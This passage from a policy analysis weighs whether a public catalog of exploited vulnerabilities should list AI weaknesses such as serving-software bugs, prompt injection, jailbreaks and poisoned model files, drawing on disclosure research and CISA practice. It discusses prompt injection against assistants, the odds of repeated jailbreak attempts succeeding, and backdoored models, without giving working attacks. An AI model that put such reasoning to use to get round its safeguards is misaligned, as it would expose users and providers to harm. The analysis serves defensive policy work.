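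Beardsley also describes a condition beyond the three on CISA's explanatory page: the flaw must matter to federal civilian agencies or to infrastructure the government cares about. This condition may partly explain why CISA lists so many fewer flaws than VulnCheck does. It would also limit what CISA could list for AI, since many people use chatbots and open-weight models that no agency runs.

Each entry in an AI catalog would add to a backlog that most organizations can't clear, so the catalog would have to be short and each entry would have to give readers something specific to do.

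### The delay before a listing

CISA says it updates the catalog within 24 hours of receiving evidence of exploitation, according to SecurityWeek, but that evidence can take months to arrive. Microsoft fixed a SharePoint flaw in July 2024, and CISA listed it in late October, according to Gregory's *CISA adds Microsoft SharePoint vulnerability to the KEV Catalog*. Delays for AI software are similar. CISA listed the LiteLLM login flaw eight weeks after its CVE record appeared and the Ray flaw after nine months.

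*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) uses dated records on 3,758 exploited flaws from CISA's catalog, several other catalogs, and decoy systems. Where evidence of exploitation came after disclosure, the median gap was 298 days, and the middle half of cases ranged from 28 days to more than three and a half years. The analysis leaves out days on which a catalog added a large backlog, since those dates reflect when the catalog was updated rather than when exploitation was seen.

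Most of the dates record when a catalog listed the flaw, not when an attack took place, so the 298 days are closer to a listing delay than to the time attackers need. They aren't purely a delay, though, because a catalog may have promptly listed an old flaw that attackers began exploiting only years after its disclosure.

Attackers seem to be getting faster. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites a dataset of 3,549 flaws paired with exploits, in which the median time from disclosure to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 in 2023 and zero in 2025. The share of flaws with an exploit on or before the day of disclosure rose from 19% to 54%. The trend is probably real but may be less steep than it looks. If the dataset groups flaws by year of disclosure, it can't yet include flaws from 2025 that attackers will first exploit in 2027, which lowers the recent medians. It also covers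 only flaws that have an exploit.

Public attack tools also often appear well before the KEV entry, sometimes years before, as Beardsley found by comparing the catalog with two free collections of exploits that security testers use. The CVE record, the KEV entry and a public tool all appeared on the same day for only one vulnerability in the catalog's history.

A fix usually exists by the time a flaw is listed. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a dated patch for 590 of their flaws. Excluding the backlog days and cases where the order was unclear, the patch came before the evidence of exploitation for 307 flaws and after it for 59, with a median delay of 7.6 days in those 59 cases. The sample is narrow because about 90% of the patch dates come from Red Hat and Microsoft, which publish them in a standard format. Many of the other flaws may well have a fix whose date nobody has recorded in machine-readable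 form.

A late listing can still help if the weakness hasn't been fixed. Half of the listed flaws that Bitsight detected were still open after nearly six months, so a warning that arrives after two months reaches many unprotected systems. AI weaknesses differ enormously in how long they last. The provider of a hosted model might block a jailbreak before a catalog's keeper had finished checking the evidence, while a poisoned model file can stay in people's software for years.

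### Who can act on an AI weakness

#### A bug in serving software

Flaws in programs such as LiteLLM, Langflow and Ray are easy to act on, because an organization that reads the entry and runs the program can install the update itself. If the update has to wait, the organization can take the system off the public internet. Under the 2026 directive, this also gives an agency more time, as Tenable explains.

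Defenders have difficulty knowing that the software is there. Beardsley cites Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a logging component that developers had built into hundreds or thousands of other products. Owners of those products often couldn't tell that they were affected, and Beardsley expects such flaws to persist for years whatever deadlines CISA sets. Starlette is similar because developers use it to build other services. An organization can find such a flaw if it keeps an accurate list of the components in its software, but many don't.

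#### A hosted model

When attackers find a weakness in a model that runs on the provider's servers, only the provider can change the model. The provider can retrain it, filter certain requests or close the attackers' accounts. Customers get the improvement without doing anything, often without hearing that there was a problem. This is good for security, but it means a catalog entry would give customers little to do.

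KEV entries end with a required action. The standard text for a 2025 MongoDB flaw, which Beardsley reproduces, requires agencies to apply the vendor's mitigations, follow CISA's guidance for cloud services, or "discontinue use of the product if mitigations are unavailable". Customers of a hosted model have no mitigation to apply, and by the time the entry appeared they would usually have no reason to stop using the model.

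If the weakness exposed customers' data, though, an entry could help them investigate. A company that learned that an assistant had been open to prompt injection from March 3 to March 19 could search its own records from that period. This resembles the forensic triage that agencies must carry out for the most dangerous KEV flaws. The provider would have to publish the dates, and the customer would need logs, either its own or the provider's. An entry about an ordinary jailbreak would not help in this way, because the attacker would have used a separate account and left no trace in the customer's records.

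Large customers could also use their contracts to learn about exploited weaknesses. CISA has told agencies to review their agreements with contractors who run systems for them, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*. An agency could ask for notice whenever a provider fixes a weakness that attackers had used. Such notice would reach affected customers more directly than a public list. Smaller customers lack this bargaining power, so a public entry may be their only way to find out.

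Supporters of a catalog could plausibly argue that an entry would put pressure on the provider. Beardsley reports that some software vendors readily share attack details with CISA because they want customers to patch quickly, while others hold back for fear of damaging their reputation. A vendor that fears a listing might try to avoid one by fixing its product sooner or by saying less about attacks. Saying less would be easy for providers of hosted models, who often hold the only evidence.

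#### An application open to prompt injection

Nobody has a general fix for prompt injection, but an application's vendor can limit what a misled model can do, as Cursor's vendor did when it restricted where the coding agent could write files. Customers can then install the new version as they would for any other flaw.

Customers can also act without the vendor's help. They can disconnect an assistant from email or shared files, stop it from reading messages from strangers, or require a person to approve anything it sends or deletes. Like isolating a vulnerable server, these steps reduce the harm without removing the weakness.

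A catalog entry could give customers a specific instruction, such as turning off an assistant's access to outside email until they have installed a certain version. Customers might not follow it, because an email assistant that can't read email from outside the company has lost most of its purpose, and organizations already take months to install updates whose only drawback is the time they take. Administrators would probably be more willing to turn off a minor feature, so an entry might work well for a weakness in an optional connection to another program and badly for one in the application's main function.

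#### An open-weight or poisoned model

A company that learns it has a poisoned model can stop using it and delete the file, and the platform that hosts the model can take it down. Neither step removes copies that other people have downloaded, renamed or built on.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, measured how far such models spread. They started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that Protect AI, a security company, had publicly flagged as unsafe. Most of their evidence concerns files that could run harmful code when someone loads them. They then searched for the models' names elsewhere:

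- 3,757 of the models, or 22%, appeared in public code on GitHub, in a total of 5,040 projects.
- 68 appeared in projects that also publish ready-made software packages, 185 packages in all.
- 136 had served as the starting point for other models. There were 419 of these derived models, with 22,963 downloads between them.
- 657 appeared in applications that anyone can use on Hugging Face, 1,239 applications in all.

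One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 GitHub projects and 82 applications, and people had trained 24 other models from it. Only four of those had moved to a safer file format.

Nguyen and colleagues also looked at how developers load flagged models in 1,156 Python files. They found no code that checked where a model came from or compared its fingerprint with a trusted one. In 533 places, the code loaded a flagged file in a way that could let hidden code run. In 261 of those, the developer had omitted or switched off an available safeguard, and in the other 272 the loading function had no safeguard.

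These counts measure possible exposure, not attacks. A model's name in a project doesn't prove that anyone runs it, and the most frequently mentioned model is one that Hugging Face made for testing. The scanner's labels can also be wrong. But the search missed private code, as well as models that projects refer to indirectly, so Nguyen and colleagues think the true exposure is probably larger.

The study also provides little evidence about models with a planted behavior. It excluded poisoned training data, and none of the 289 models whose loading code Nguyen and colleagues examined in detail had a backdoor flag. When the danger is code hidden in the file, a developer can often keep the model and switch to a safer format or turn on the loading function's safeguard. A safer format doesn't remove a behavior planted in the weights, so the reliable course is to stop using the model and anything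 derived from it. Models with planted behavior probably spread along the same routes, but the study doesn't test this.

Thousands of projects used the models even though the flags were public throughout. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this happened because the warning stays on the model's page when the model is used elsewhere, though it could also mean that developers would ignore a catalog. Developers of ordinary software have tools that check a project's components against lists of known flaws and alert them to matches, but Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. They recommend machine-readable vulnerability records for models, and warnings when a program downloads a flagged one. Many AI frameworks rely on the same few download functions, so adding warnings to those would protect many projects.

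That is a fairly strong argument for a catalog of poisoned models, if tools can read it. A short list of files that attackers have demonstrably used is also a much stronger signal than bare flags on 16,977 models.

An entry on a jailbreak of an open-weight model would be useful only to companies that offer the model to the public, which could add their own filters. The developer can release a version that refuses more often but can't recall the old one, and someone who wants a model without refusals will keep it. Honest users don't need to do anything.

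### CISA's requirement of a clear remediation

A weakness can meet CISA's third criterion without a vendor's update. If an update were required, the criterion would exclude nearly every weakness in a model. SecurityWeek reports that a workaround or mitigation is enough. Beardsley adds that CISA sometimes accepts a change of settings, and occasionally the only option is to retire the product. In its catalog entry for a 2016 flaw in Adobe's Flash Player, CISA tells agencies to disconnect the player because Adobe no longer supports it.

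There is a close precedent for listing poisoned models. In December 2025 CISA listed ASUS Live Update, a program that keeps ASUS computers up to date, under the heading "embedded malicious code", because the product contained something harmful rather than an ordinary programming mistake. Agencies had three weeks to deal with it. Telling them to delete a particular model file would be no more unusual.

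But the action has to be realistic. Beardsley's example is a Windows flaw that the BlackLotus malware exploits (CVE-2022-21894). The National Security Agency has published a guide to defending against BlackLotus, but following it takes some effort and expertise. As of early 2026 CISA had still not listed the flaw, because there was no simpler fix and CISA could hardly tell agencies to give up Windows.

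The same test sorts the AI weaknesses fairly well:

| Weakness | Who can act | Realistic action | Would it meet the third criterion? | Is a late entry still useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in serving software | whoever runs the software | install the update | yes | yes, while unpatched copies remain |
| Prompt injection in an installed application | vendor and customer | update, or cut off access to data and tools | usually | yes, until customers update |
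| Prompt injection in a hosted assistant | mainly the provider | customers can turn off a feature or check their records | doubtful | yes, for checking records |
| Jailbreak of a hosted model | provider | none for customers | no | rarely |
| Jailbreak of an open-weight model | companies that offer the model | add a filter | no | rarely |
| Poisoned model file | whoever downloaded it | delete the file and models derived from it | yes | yes, copies can last for years |

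Withdrawing a model is a practical remedy only when there is something safer to switch to. A company with a poisoned model can usually download a clean one of the same kind, but a company worried about a jailbreak would often find the same weakness in its next choice of model, as AVID's reports suggest. Giving up language models altogether would be as impractical for that company as giving up Windows would be for an agency.

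A new catalog could include vulnerabilities that have no fix. VulnCheck's list does, because its main purpose is to help customers detect attacks, and Beardsley regards that as a reasonable goal for a different kind of list. Even without a fix, a security team can watch for signs of the attack or postpone a planned product. CISA has less freedom to list such vulnerabilities because more than 100 agencies have to act on every entry, so each one creates a lot of work and a mistaken one is embarrassing.

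Dropping the criterion would help less with jailbreaks than it might appear, though. The people best placed to act on a jailbreak work at the companies that train models or offer them to the public. There are few enough major providers that a researcher can write to them directly, and the provider of a hosted model may well have found the attack in its own logs. A public entry would tell them little more than a private report could.

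## What a public entry tells attackers

Attackers can read a public catalog as easily as defenders can. The last premise in the argument for listing AI weaknesses is that defenders gain more from an entry than attackers learn from it. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what the entry contains.

### What attackers can learn

An entry could reveal up to four things:

- that a weakness exists
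- that it works in practice, against real targets
- which products have it
- how to use it

A KEV entry covers everything on this list except how to use the weakness. CISA calls a 2021 flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email server "unspecified" and adds only that it lets attackers run code remotely and belongs to a group of flaws known as ProxyLogon. For a flaw in Adobe ColdFusion, a tool for building websites, CISA also names the type of mistake, which is that the program rebuilds stored objects from untrusted data. Attackers who read this know where to start looking, but still have to find the mistake and write code that exploits it.

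The CVE record already names the flaw and the product before CISA lists it, so a listing adds only that somebody has used the flaw in a real attack. Sometimes even that is already public. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that gathers early warnings from social media. In March and April 2026 it picked up eight flaws between 0.4 and 13.4 days before CISA listed them, and it issued 95 reports on them in that time. One of the eight, the Langflow flaw that CISA listed in March, already had 34 reports. These are only the flaws that the system caught early, so they don't show how often a listing is the first public news of an attack.

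A weakness in a model usually has no CVE record. Unless researchers have already written about it, a catalog entry could be the first public notice that a particular model has the weakness and that it can be exploited. The most relevant evidence for an AI catalog is therefore what attackers do when a flaw first becomes public.

### Swire's model

Software experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while armies teach that loose lips sink ships. In a 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes, the law professor Peter Swire tried to work out when each side is right. The answer depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders:

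| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | public domain | open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | military | information sharing |

Open-source developers publish their code because strangers may find and fix mistakes in it, and they assume that attackers learn little. An army that publishes its defensive plans helps the enemy and gains almost nothing, since it can give its own soldiers orders directly. Information sharing is harder to judge because publication helps both attackers and defenders a lot. An entry about a weakness that attackers are using will often have this effect.

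Swire thinks secrecy works best against a first attack. It works much less well for firewalls or mass-market software, which attackers can probe repeatedly with little effort until they understand the defenses. Disclosure is most useful when a product has many independent users, nobody can order them to protect themselves, and nobody can warn only the friendly ones.

Those conditions apply to most users of LiteLLM and to people who have downloaded a poisoned model. A hosted model is closer to the military case, because one company runs it and can change it without telling anyone. But attackers can easily try one phrasing after another on a hosted chatbot, so the provider can't rely on secrecy for long either.

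According to the Shostack + Friends Blog, Swire compares the open-source view with the strongest form of the efficient-market theory, in which share prices already reflect all information. By analogy, attackers already know everything relevant, so disclosure can't help them. The blog objects that the open-source argument requires only that attackers already know enough. Some attackers already know enough about an actively exploited weakness, so the effect of a public entry depends on how many others would learn about the weakness from it.

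### Rescorla's doubts

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (presented in 2004 and published in a journal in 2005), Rescorla doubted that researchers should publish most of the flaws they find, or even look for them.

Suppose a researcher is the first person to find a flaw. Publishing it together with a fix leads to some damage, because attackers read about the flaw and use it on computers whose owners haven't installed the fix. Rescorla calls this the cost of public exploitation. If the researcher keeps quiet and nobody else ever finds the flaw, there is no damage at all. If attackers do find it, they exploit it privately for a while, and then it becomes public anyway, so the damage is the private cost plus the public cost. If p is the chance that attackers find the flaw on their own, publishing is better only when:

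p × (private cost + public cost) > public cost

For example, with invented numbers, if the private cost is 20 and the public cost is 100, the researcher should publish only if the chance of attackers finding the flaw is above 83%.

Rescorla used a US government database of flaws to try to estimate how likely two people are to find the same one. If researchers were using up a limited supply of flaws in each program, two people would be fairly likely to find the same flaw, and the rate of discovery would fall over time. The data showed at most a weak decline. On the most favorable estimate, half of a program's flaws would be found in about two and a half years, and Rescorla could not rule out that there was no decline.

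Even if attackers eventually find every flaw, most people would rather suffer the damage later than now. Rescorla discounted future damage by 3% to 12% a year. At those rates, discovery by attackers would have to cause roughly 12% to 52% more damage than discovery by a researcher for early publication to be worthwhile. Rescorla thought even 10% more was unlikely.

The weak point is the assumption that people find flaws more or less at random. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that how often this happens was an open question that needed more study.

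An attacker has already found every weakness in a catalog of exploited weaknesses. Rescorla accepts that this changes the calculation, because disclosure then has an immediate benefit as well as an immediate cost.

But the formula also assumes that keeping a flaw secret only delays the day everyone learns of it. Rescorla notes that a vendor may be able to fix a flaw without disclosing it, so that day might never come. Secret fixes are generally impossible in open-source software, because anyone can read the changes. Even in closed software, a fix may not stay secret, because attackers were rumored to study updates to work out what the vendor had fixed.

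Outsiders can't download and study an update to a hosted model. If the provider finds a jailbreak in its logs and blocks it, most attackers may never hear of it, and a catalog entry would tell more of them about it for little benefit. The provider of an open-weight model can't block a jailbreak everywhere, because copies of the old version stay in circulation.

### Attacks after disclosure

#### The honeypot study

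In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) measured how attackers react when a flaw becomes public. They used traffic recorded by 14 honeypots running Windows, Linux and other systems during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They chose 328 flaws at random from the same database Rescorla used, and counted attempts to exploit each one by matching the traffic against known attack patterns. In each period, a flaw was secret, published without a patch, or patched.

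One study compared the change in attacks on published flaws with the change for flaws that were still secret, and estimated that publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. When it used a regression that allowed for permanent differences between flaws, the estimate fell to 0.11. The estimated effect of releasing a patch for an already published flaw also changed direction, from a reduction of 0.48 attacks a day with the first method to an increase of 0.17 with the second.

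The larger estimate for publication is shaky. It averages eight comparisons between successive periods, and nearly all of it comes from the first three, each with a standard error of about two attacks a day. The last four comparisons gave estimates that were negative or close to zero. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few busy days could change the result a lot.

The first attack on a flaw came an average of 16 days after publication if there was a patch, and 40 days if there wasn't. Arora and colleagues conclude from this difference that attackers learn from the patch and expect many users to be slow to install it.

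All of these figures count attempted attacks. Arora and colleagues had no data on how many would have succeeded on a real computer, and they point out that damage could stay low even as attacks increased if users had installed the patch. Their decoys also missed attacks aimed at particular organizations.

#### Flaws that attackers already knew

Attackers had not exploited most of the flaws in that study, whereas they have exploited every flaw in the KEV catalog. A study by Bilge and Dumitraş, summarized by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, is a closer comparison. Bilge and Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by up to a factor of 100,000.

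That is the strongest evidence that publicity can spread the use of a flaw from a few attackers to many. But the multiple is a maximum, and a large one is easy to reach when the starting number is tiny. The early attacks may also have been individually worse than the later ones. Rescorla expects that attackers who have a flaw to themselves will use it on valuable targets first.

#### Earlier attacks, but not more

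Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham had much more data on attacks, with 2.4 billion alerts from security systems at 960 firms. Their 2015 study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compares two ways of disclosing a flaw. Under full disclosure, the finder tells everyone at once. Under limited disclosure, the finder tells the vendor or security companies first to give them a head start.

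Under full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms, and the risk of a first attack was higher, but the total number of attacks was about the same. In an article for the LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham explain that attacks started sooner and ended sooner. They think defenders also reacted faster, so attackers gave up on the flaw and moved to another. They warn against concluding that limited disclosure is better.

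They also warn that the benefit of disclosure may shrink when defenders are already overburdened, as many now are.

Neither study covered listings of exploited flaws. CISA normally lists a flaw after it has become public and the vendor has released an update, so attackers probably learn much less from a listing than from the original disclosure. An entry for a model weakness with no earlier public record could have an effect closer to what these studies measured.

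### Do ransomware groups use the KEV catalog?

The most direct claim that a listing attracts attackers came from Jones in The Register in February 2025. Jones reported that attackers were monitoring databases of exploited flaws, and that ransomware criminals had used 28% of the flaws in the KEV catalog in 2024. Jones argued that it is logical for criminals to plan attacks with the list, since it shows which flaws have worked for others.

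The 28% figure comes from GreyNoise's *2025 Mass Internet Exploitation Report* (2025). GreyNoise is a security company with thousands of decoy sensors in 75 countries. It writes a detection rule, or tag, for each kind of activity it wants to recognize. It created 573 tags in 2024, of which 84 matched entries in the KEV catalog. Of these, 24 (28%) concerned flaws that also had known links to ransomware. The figure is therefore a share of the KEV-matching rules that one company created in one year, not a share of the catalog. A link to ransomware also doesn't mean that criminals used the flaw in 2024.

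The sample is also skewed toward flaws that attackers exploit from the internet, because those are the attacks GreyNoise's sensors detect. Ransomware gangs use many flaws only after they are inside a network. In an earlier post, GreyNoise reported that it had tags for only about 35% of the KEV flaws that CISA had linked to ransomware.

The 28% doesn't show that listing a flaw leads criminals to use it, because CISA could have listed the flaws after ransomware groups started using them. GreyNoise's sensors recorded activity on 51 of the flaws that CISA listed in 2024, and for 29 of them the activity started before the listing. The listing could have prompted the activity GreyNoise saw only for the other 22, and even for these the evidence is weak. GreyNoise had tags for only about half of the flaws when CISA listed them, so it could easily have missed earlier attacks. In the most extreme case,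 it first saw an attack six months after the listing, but its tag was a few months late.

GreyNoise later tracked changes to the field in which CISA records ransomware use. In 2025 CISA changed 59 entries from "unknown" to "known", between 1 and 1,353 days after listing the flaw. It changed 14 of them on a single day, May 12. The dates show when CISA updated its records, so they don't establish that ransomware groups followed the list. Some gangs may have been using a flaw long before CISA had enough evidence to say so.

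The overlap between the catalog and ransomware has another possible explanation. Recorded Future (2024), a threat intelligence company, found that the flaws ransomware groups target most widely are in software that large companies commonly use, and are easy to exploit with ready-made tools. Usually only one or two groups target flaws that need custom work. CISA is also more likely to hear about attacks on popular, easily exploited products, so the same flaws would end up in the catalog and in ransomware attacks even if no criminal ever read the catalog.

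*GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) comes closest to testing the listing itself. It measures interest in public exploit code on GitHub by counting the people who bookmark or copy the code. The paper finds that this interest helps predict which flaws attackers exploit and is not a reaction to CISA's listing. These counts measure attention rather than attacks, and many of the people who bookmark such code are presumably defenders and researchers.

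A better test would compare attacks on a flaw before and after CISA lists it with attacks on similar flaws that VulnCheck has listed as exploited but CISA has not. None of these studies does this. Some criminals probably consult the KEV catalog, but nobody has shown that a listing increases attacks.

### How many extra attacks would cancel the benefit

Arora and colleagues give a simple formula for successful attacks. They multiply the number of attempts by the share of computers that have the flaw, and then by the share of those whose owners haven't patched it. With the two shares combined into one:

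successful attacks = attempts × unprotected share

In an example with invented numbers, attackers make 100 attempts to exploit a weakness, and 80 succeed because 80% of the targets are unprotected. A listing then doubles the attempts to 200.

| Unprotected share after the listing | Successful attacks | Effect of the listing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | helps |
| 40% | 80 | none |
| 50% | 100 | harms |

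If attempts double after a public entry, the unprotected share has to fall by more than half for successful attacks to decrease. If attempts rise by only 10%, an unprotected share of 80% has to fall below about 73%. If attempts don't rise at all, which may well be usual for KEV entries, any extra protection is a gain.

The table overstates the listing's benefit in one way, because some defenders would have protected themselves anyway. If the unprotected share would have fallen to 60% without a listing, 100 attempts would have produced 60 successful attacks, and the listing in the table's first row would have achieved nothing. The comparison should be between the same month with and without the listing, not the months before and after it.

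Attackers can react to a listing within hours, while defenders often take weeks. A listing could therefore increase attacks in the first week and still reduce the total over a year. Mitra and Ransbotham found a similar early rise under full disclosure, but in their data the total number of attacks was about equal with and without it.

### What changes for models

If the provider of a hosted model has already fixed a weakness, publishing it does that model no harm. But the weakness may affect other companies' models, and attackers who read that a method worked on one model would naturally try it on the rest. Software has a similar problem with shared components, but a software vendor can check whether its product contains a component, while a model developer has to test the method and can do so only if somebody describes it.

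Fixes are also partial, which the formula doesn't show. Suppose that after an update a jailbreak works on only 4% of attempts (another invented number). An attacker who tries 50 times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, if each attempt is independent and the provider doesn't close the account. The provider then depends more on noticing the attempts than on the update. Swire makes this point about repeated, low-effort attacks, and it means that an entry that encourages more people to try could do harm even after a fix that blocks most attempts.

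The biggest difference between software flaws and jailbreaks is how much a short description gives away. CISA can name the type of mistake in ColdFusion because exploiting it still takes a lot of technical work. With a jailbreak, the idea is most of what an attacker needs, and anyone can try it by typing a prompt. A description that let another developer recognize the method would also let an attacker use it. A vaguer entry would be safe but would tell readers almost nothing.

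Often, many attackers already know the method being exploited, as with the public jailbreaks that state-backed hackers tried on Gemini. A catalog entry on such a method would reveal little except whether it still works, but that would save attackers from testing a long list of outdated methods.

An entry would also tell attackers that someone has noticed them. Swire's article includes secret surveillance among the cases where secrecy may improve security. If a provider is watching an espionage group's accounts, publishing the group's method could prompt it to switch methods and open new accounts. Entries for ordinary software also alert attackers, but outsiders can detect those attackers again with decoys, which isn't possible on a hosted model.

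Poisoned models are the easiest case. The attacker who planted the behavior already knows about it, and others can't readily use it without knowing what triggers it. An entry only has to identify the file, so attack attempts should hardly rise, while every deleted copy reduces the share of users who are unprotected. Outsiders could search the named file for the trigger, but that would take a lot of work, and the people they could attack would already have a reason to delete the file.

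### Withholding, delaying and restricting information

Publishers can disclose a weakness without revealing everything about it. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, criticized Swire's article on this point, noting that supporters of disclosure don't recommend revealing every detail. People who handle vulnerabilities have tried three ways of publishing less.

#### Leaving out details

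CISA already does this in its entries. GitHub is more open to code that shows how to exploit a flaw. According to Akhoundali and colleagues, it once removed an exploit for the ProxyLogon flaws in Exchange Server. After feedback from security researchers, it decided to allow material that both attackers and defenders can use, though it may remove files that people use to deliver attacks. The argument for this policy is that attackers trade exploits privately anyway, so a ban mostly hurts defenders.

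The argument for publishing exploit details is weaker for hosted models. Someone who runs a Microsoft Exchange server can use exploit code to test it and check that the update worked. A customer of a hosted chatbot can test a jailbreak too, but can't change the model afterward. Developers of other models need the details, but they can get them privately.

#### Delaying an entry

CISA's requirement of a clear remediation in effect delays publication. Arora and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work by their group, which found that a coordinator should give the vendor a deadline and then publish, rather than keep the flaw secret permanently or disclose it immediately, because the prospect of publication pushes the vendor to finish a patch. Their group also found that vendors release patches earlier when a flaw becomes public early, and faster still when CERT/CC discloses it. Rescorla complained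 in 2004 that there was no good data showing that embarrassment makes vendors produce more secure software. The later finding partly fills that gap, but it concerns how quickly vendors release patches, not the quality of their software.

Delaying publication does more harm when attackers are already using the weakness, because customers stay exposed while they wait. For a prompt injection in an email assistant, the keeper of a catalog could immediately advise customers to turn off a particular feature, then add the explanation after the vendor had released an update. Attackers would learn which feature to look at, but customers who followed the advice would have turned that feature off. Whether this helps depends on whether enough customers follow the advice, as in the break-even calculation above.

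#### Restricting who sees it

The Shostack + Friends Blog distinguishes public, underground, and restricted markets for information about flaws. Restricted markets include groups in which companies in the same industry share warnings. MITRE's AI Incident Sharing is a restricted scheme for AI.

Mitra and Ransbotham doubt that restricting vulnerability information works for long, because it is hard to decide who deserves to know and hard to keep the information secret once it leaves the original circle. They also note that weaker and less sophisticated groups may be harmed more by these decisions. A small company is unlikely to belong to a trusted group, but it is also less able to react quickly to a public warning.

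Organizations that ask for secrecy may have motives besides security. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarizes a later article in which Swire distinguishes hiding information for security from hiding it to stay ahead of competitors. A model provider that declines to publish a jailbreak may be protecting the public, its reputation or both, and outsiders can't tell which. This is a reason for someone other than the provider to decide what stays out of an entry.

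#### What to publish for each weakness

A careful keeper could combine these measures, depending on what attackers would gain:

| Weakness | What attackers would learn from an entry | What to publish, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in serving software | that others are using a flaw already on the CVE list | a normal KEV entry, at once |
| Prompt injection in an installed application | which feature to attack | the feature to turn off, at once; the affected versions, with the update |
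| Prompt injection in a hosted assistant | little, after the fix | the dates of exposure, after the fix |
| Jailbreak | a method that may work on other models | no public entry at first; details privately to other model developers |
| Poisoned model file | little without the trigger | the file's name and fingerprint, at once; never the trigger |

The bug in serving software and the poisoned file pass the test fairly easily, and the two kinds of prompt injection pass if the keeper gets the timing right. Jailbreaks fail because an entry would raise the number of attempts while customers could not lower the unprotected share. A keeper could publish the method after other developers had retrained their models against it, but by then the entry would help researchers more than defenders.

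## Who could keep the catalog, and in what form

To publish entries safely, whoever keeps the catalog would have to judge what to leave out and how long to wait, and both readers and AI companies would have to accept those decisions. Several organizations could take on the job, but none is well suited to it, and those with the most experience are already struggling to keep up with ordinary software flaws.

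### What a keeper needs

Federal agencies have to obey the KEV catalog, and many companies follow it because they trust CISA to have checked the evidence. An AI catalog would start without that history. To earn the same standing, its keeper would need:

- a mandate, so that the job clearly belongs to it and, preferably, somebody has to act on its entries
- access to evidence, much of which only model providers hold
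- independence from the companies whose products it lists
- funds that will survive a bad budget year
- a procedure for disputing an entry, or the absence of one

It is hard for one organization to have evidence of exploitation, independence from AI companies, and a stable budget and priorities. An AI company has the evidence but is not independent. A government agency can be independent of the companies, but its budget and priorities may change with each administration.

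The dispute procedure would matter more for AI models than for software because tests of a jailbreak can give conflicting results, while running a program usually settles whether it has a flaw. CISA has had to retract even an ordinary entry, removing one for a D-Link router in December 2023 because it no longer considered the evidence sufficient.

### CISA

CISA already keeps such a catalog for software and has made some preparations for AI. In January 2025 it issued a playbook on how companies can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI systems to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry. The playbook also explains the protections for that information and what CISA does after receiving it (CISA, 2025).

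Since then CISA has lost many of its staff. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the agency never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. CISA also had no access at first to Mythos, Anthropic's model with unusual hacking ability, although other agencies did. An industry source told Axios that companies now find it harder to know with whom to share threat intelligence, which is a serious problem for a list that depends on voluntary reports from companies. Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) reports that CISA had no visible part in the AI security task force the president announced in October 2026.

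CISA's KEV catalog grew faster in 2026 than in 2025 despite the cuts. But an entry on an AI model would take more work than one on a piece of software, and CISA would need people who can test models.

CISA doesn't compete with AI companies, but it belongs to a government that has had a dispute with one of them over a jailbreak. On June 12, 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic objected that the reason was only a narrow jailbreak, and it restored both models at the end of the month after reaching an agreement with the government. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) calls the handling a "pickup game" in which government and industry had no shared facts, and argues for a center where the two would exchange information about AI threats.

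An agreed record of how far the jailbreak reached might have shortened that dispute. But the episode also counts against having CISA keep such records, because an AI company that reports a jailbreak to one federal agency now has to wonder whether another will order it to withdraw the model.

### The CVE Program and NIST

The CVE Program is the natural place to assign identifiers to model weaknesses. It also has the most developed procedure for disputes, since a researcher can appeal when a vendor refuses to assign an ID. But it doesn't collect evidence of attacks, so it could supply identifiers for a catalog but not choose the entries.

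The program came close to shutting down in 2025. On April 15, MITRE warned the program's board that its government contract would run out the next day. CISA extended the contract for 11 months just before the deadline, and later described the problem as one of contract administration. Some board members responded by setting up the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit they hoped would end the program's dependence on one government.

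CISA is still the CVE program's only sponsor. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads CISA's vulnerability coordination branch, told a conference that the program's contracts and funding were secure and that "Funding has never been an issue", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Cerkovnik gave no details. Whatever caused the 2025 scare, a lapse in the program would also disrupt the KEV catalog, because every entry in it needs a CVE ID.

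The quality of the program's data is another concern, and in September 2026 CISA published a plan to improve it. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts were skeptical because the plan didn't deal with software identifiers and CISA hadn't released the baseline figures for measuring progress. Precise identifiers matter even more for AI models, which people copy, alter and upload again under new names.

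At the program's forum in July 2026, Daniel Larson of CISA described growing queues at the CNAs of last resort, which handle flaws in products that no other CNA covers. According to the CVE Program, these CNAs often have to make decisions with incomplete information, or can't tell who is responsible for an abandoned project. They would probably have to handle many poisoned models too, since whoever planted the behavior is unlikely to help write the record. The forum produced no clear agreement on how far to change the program.

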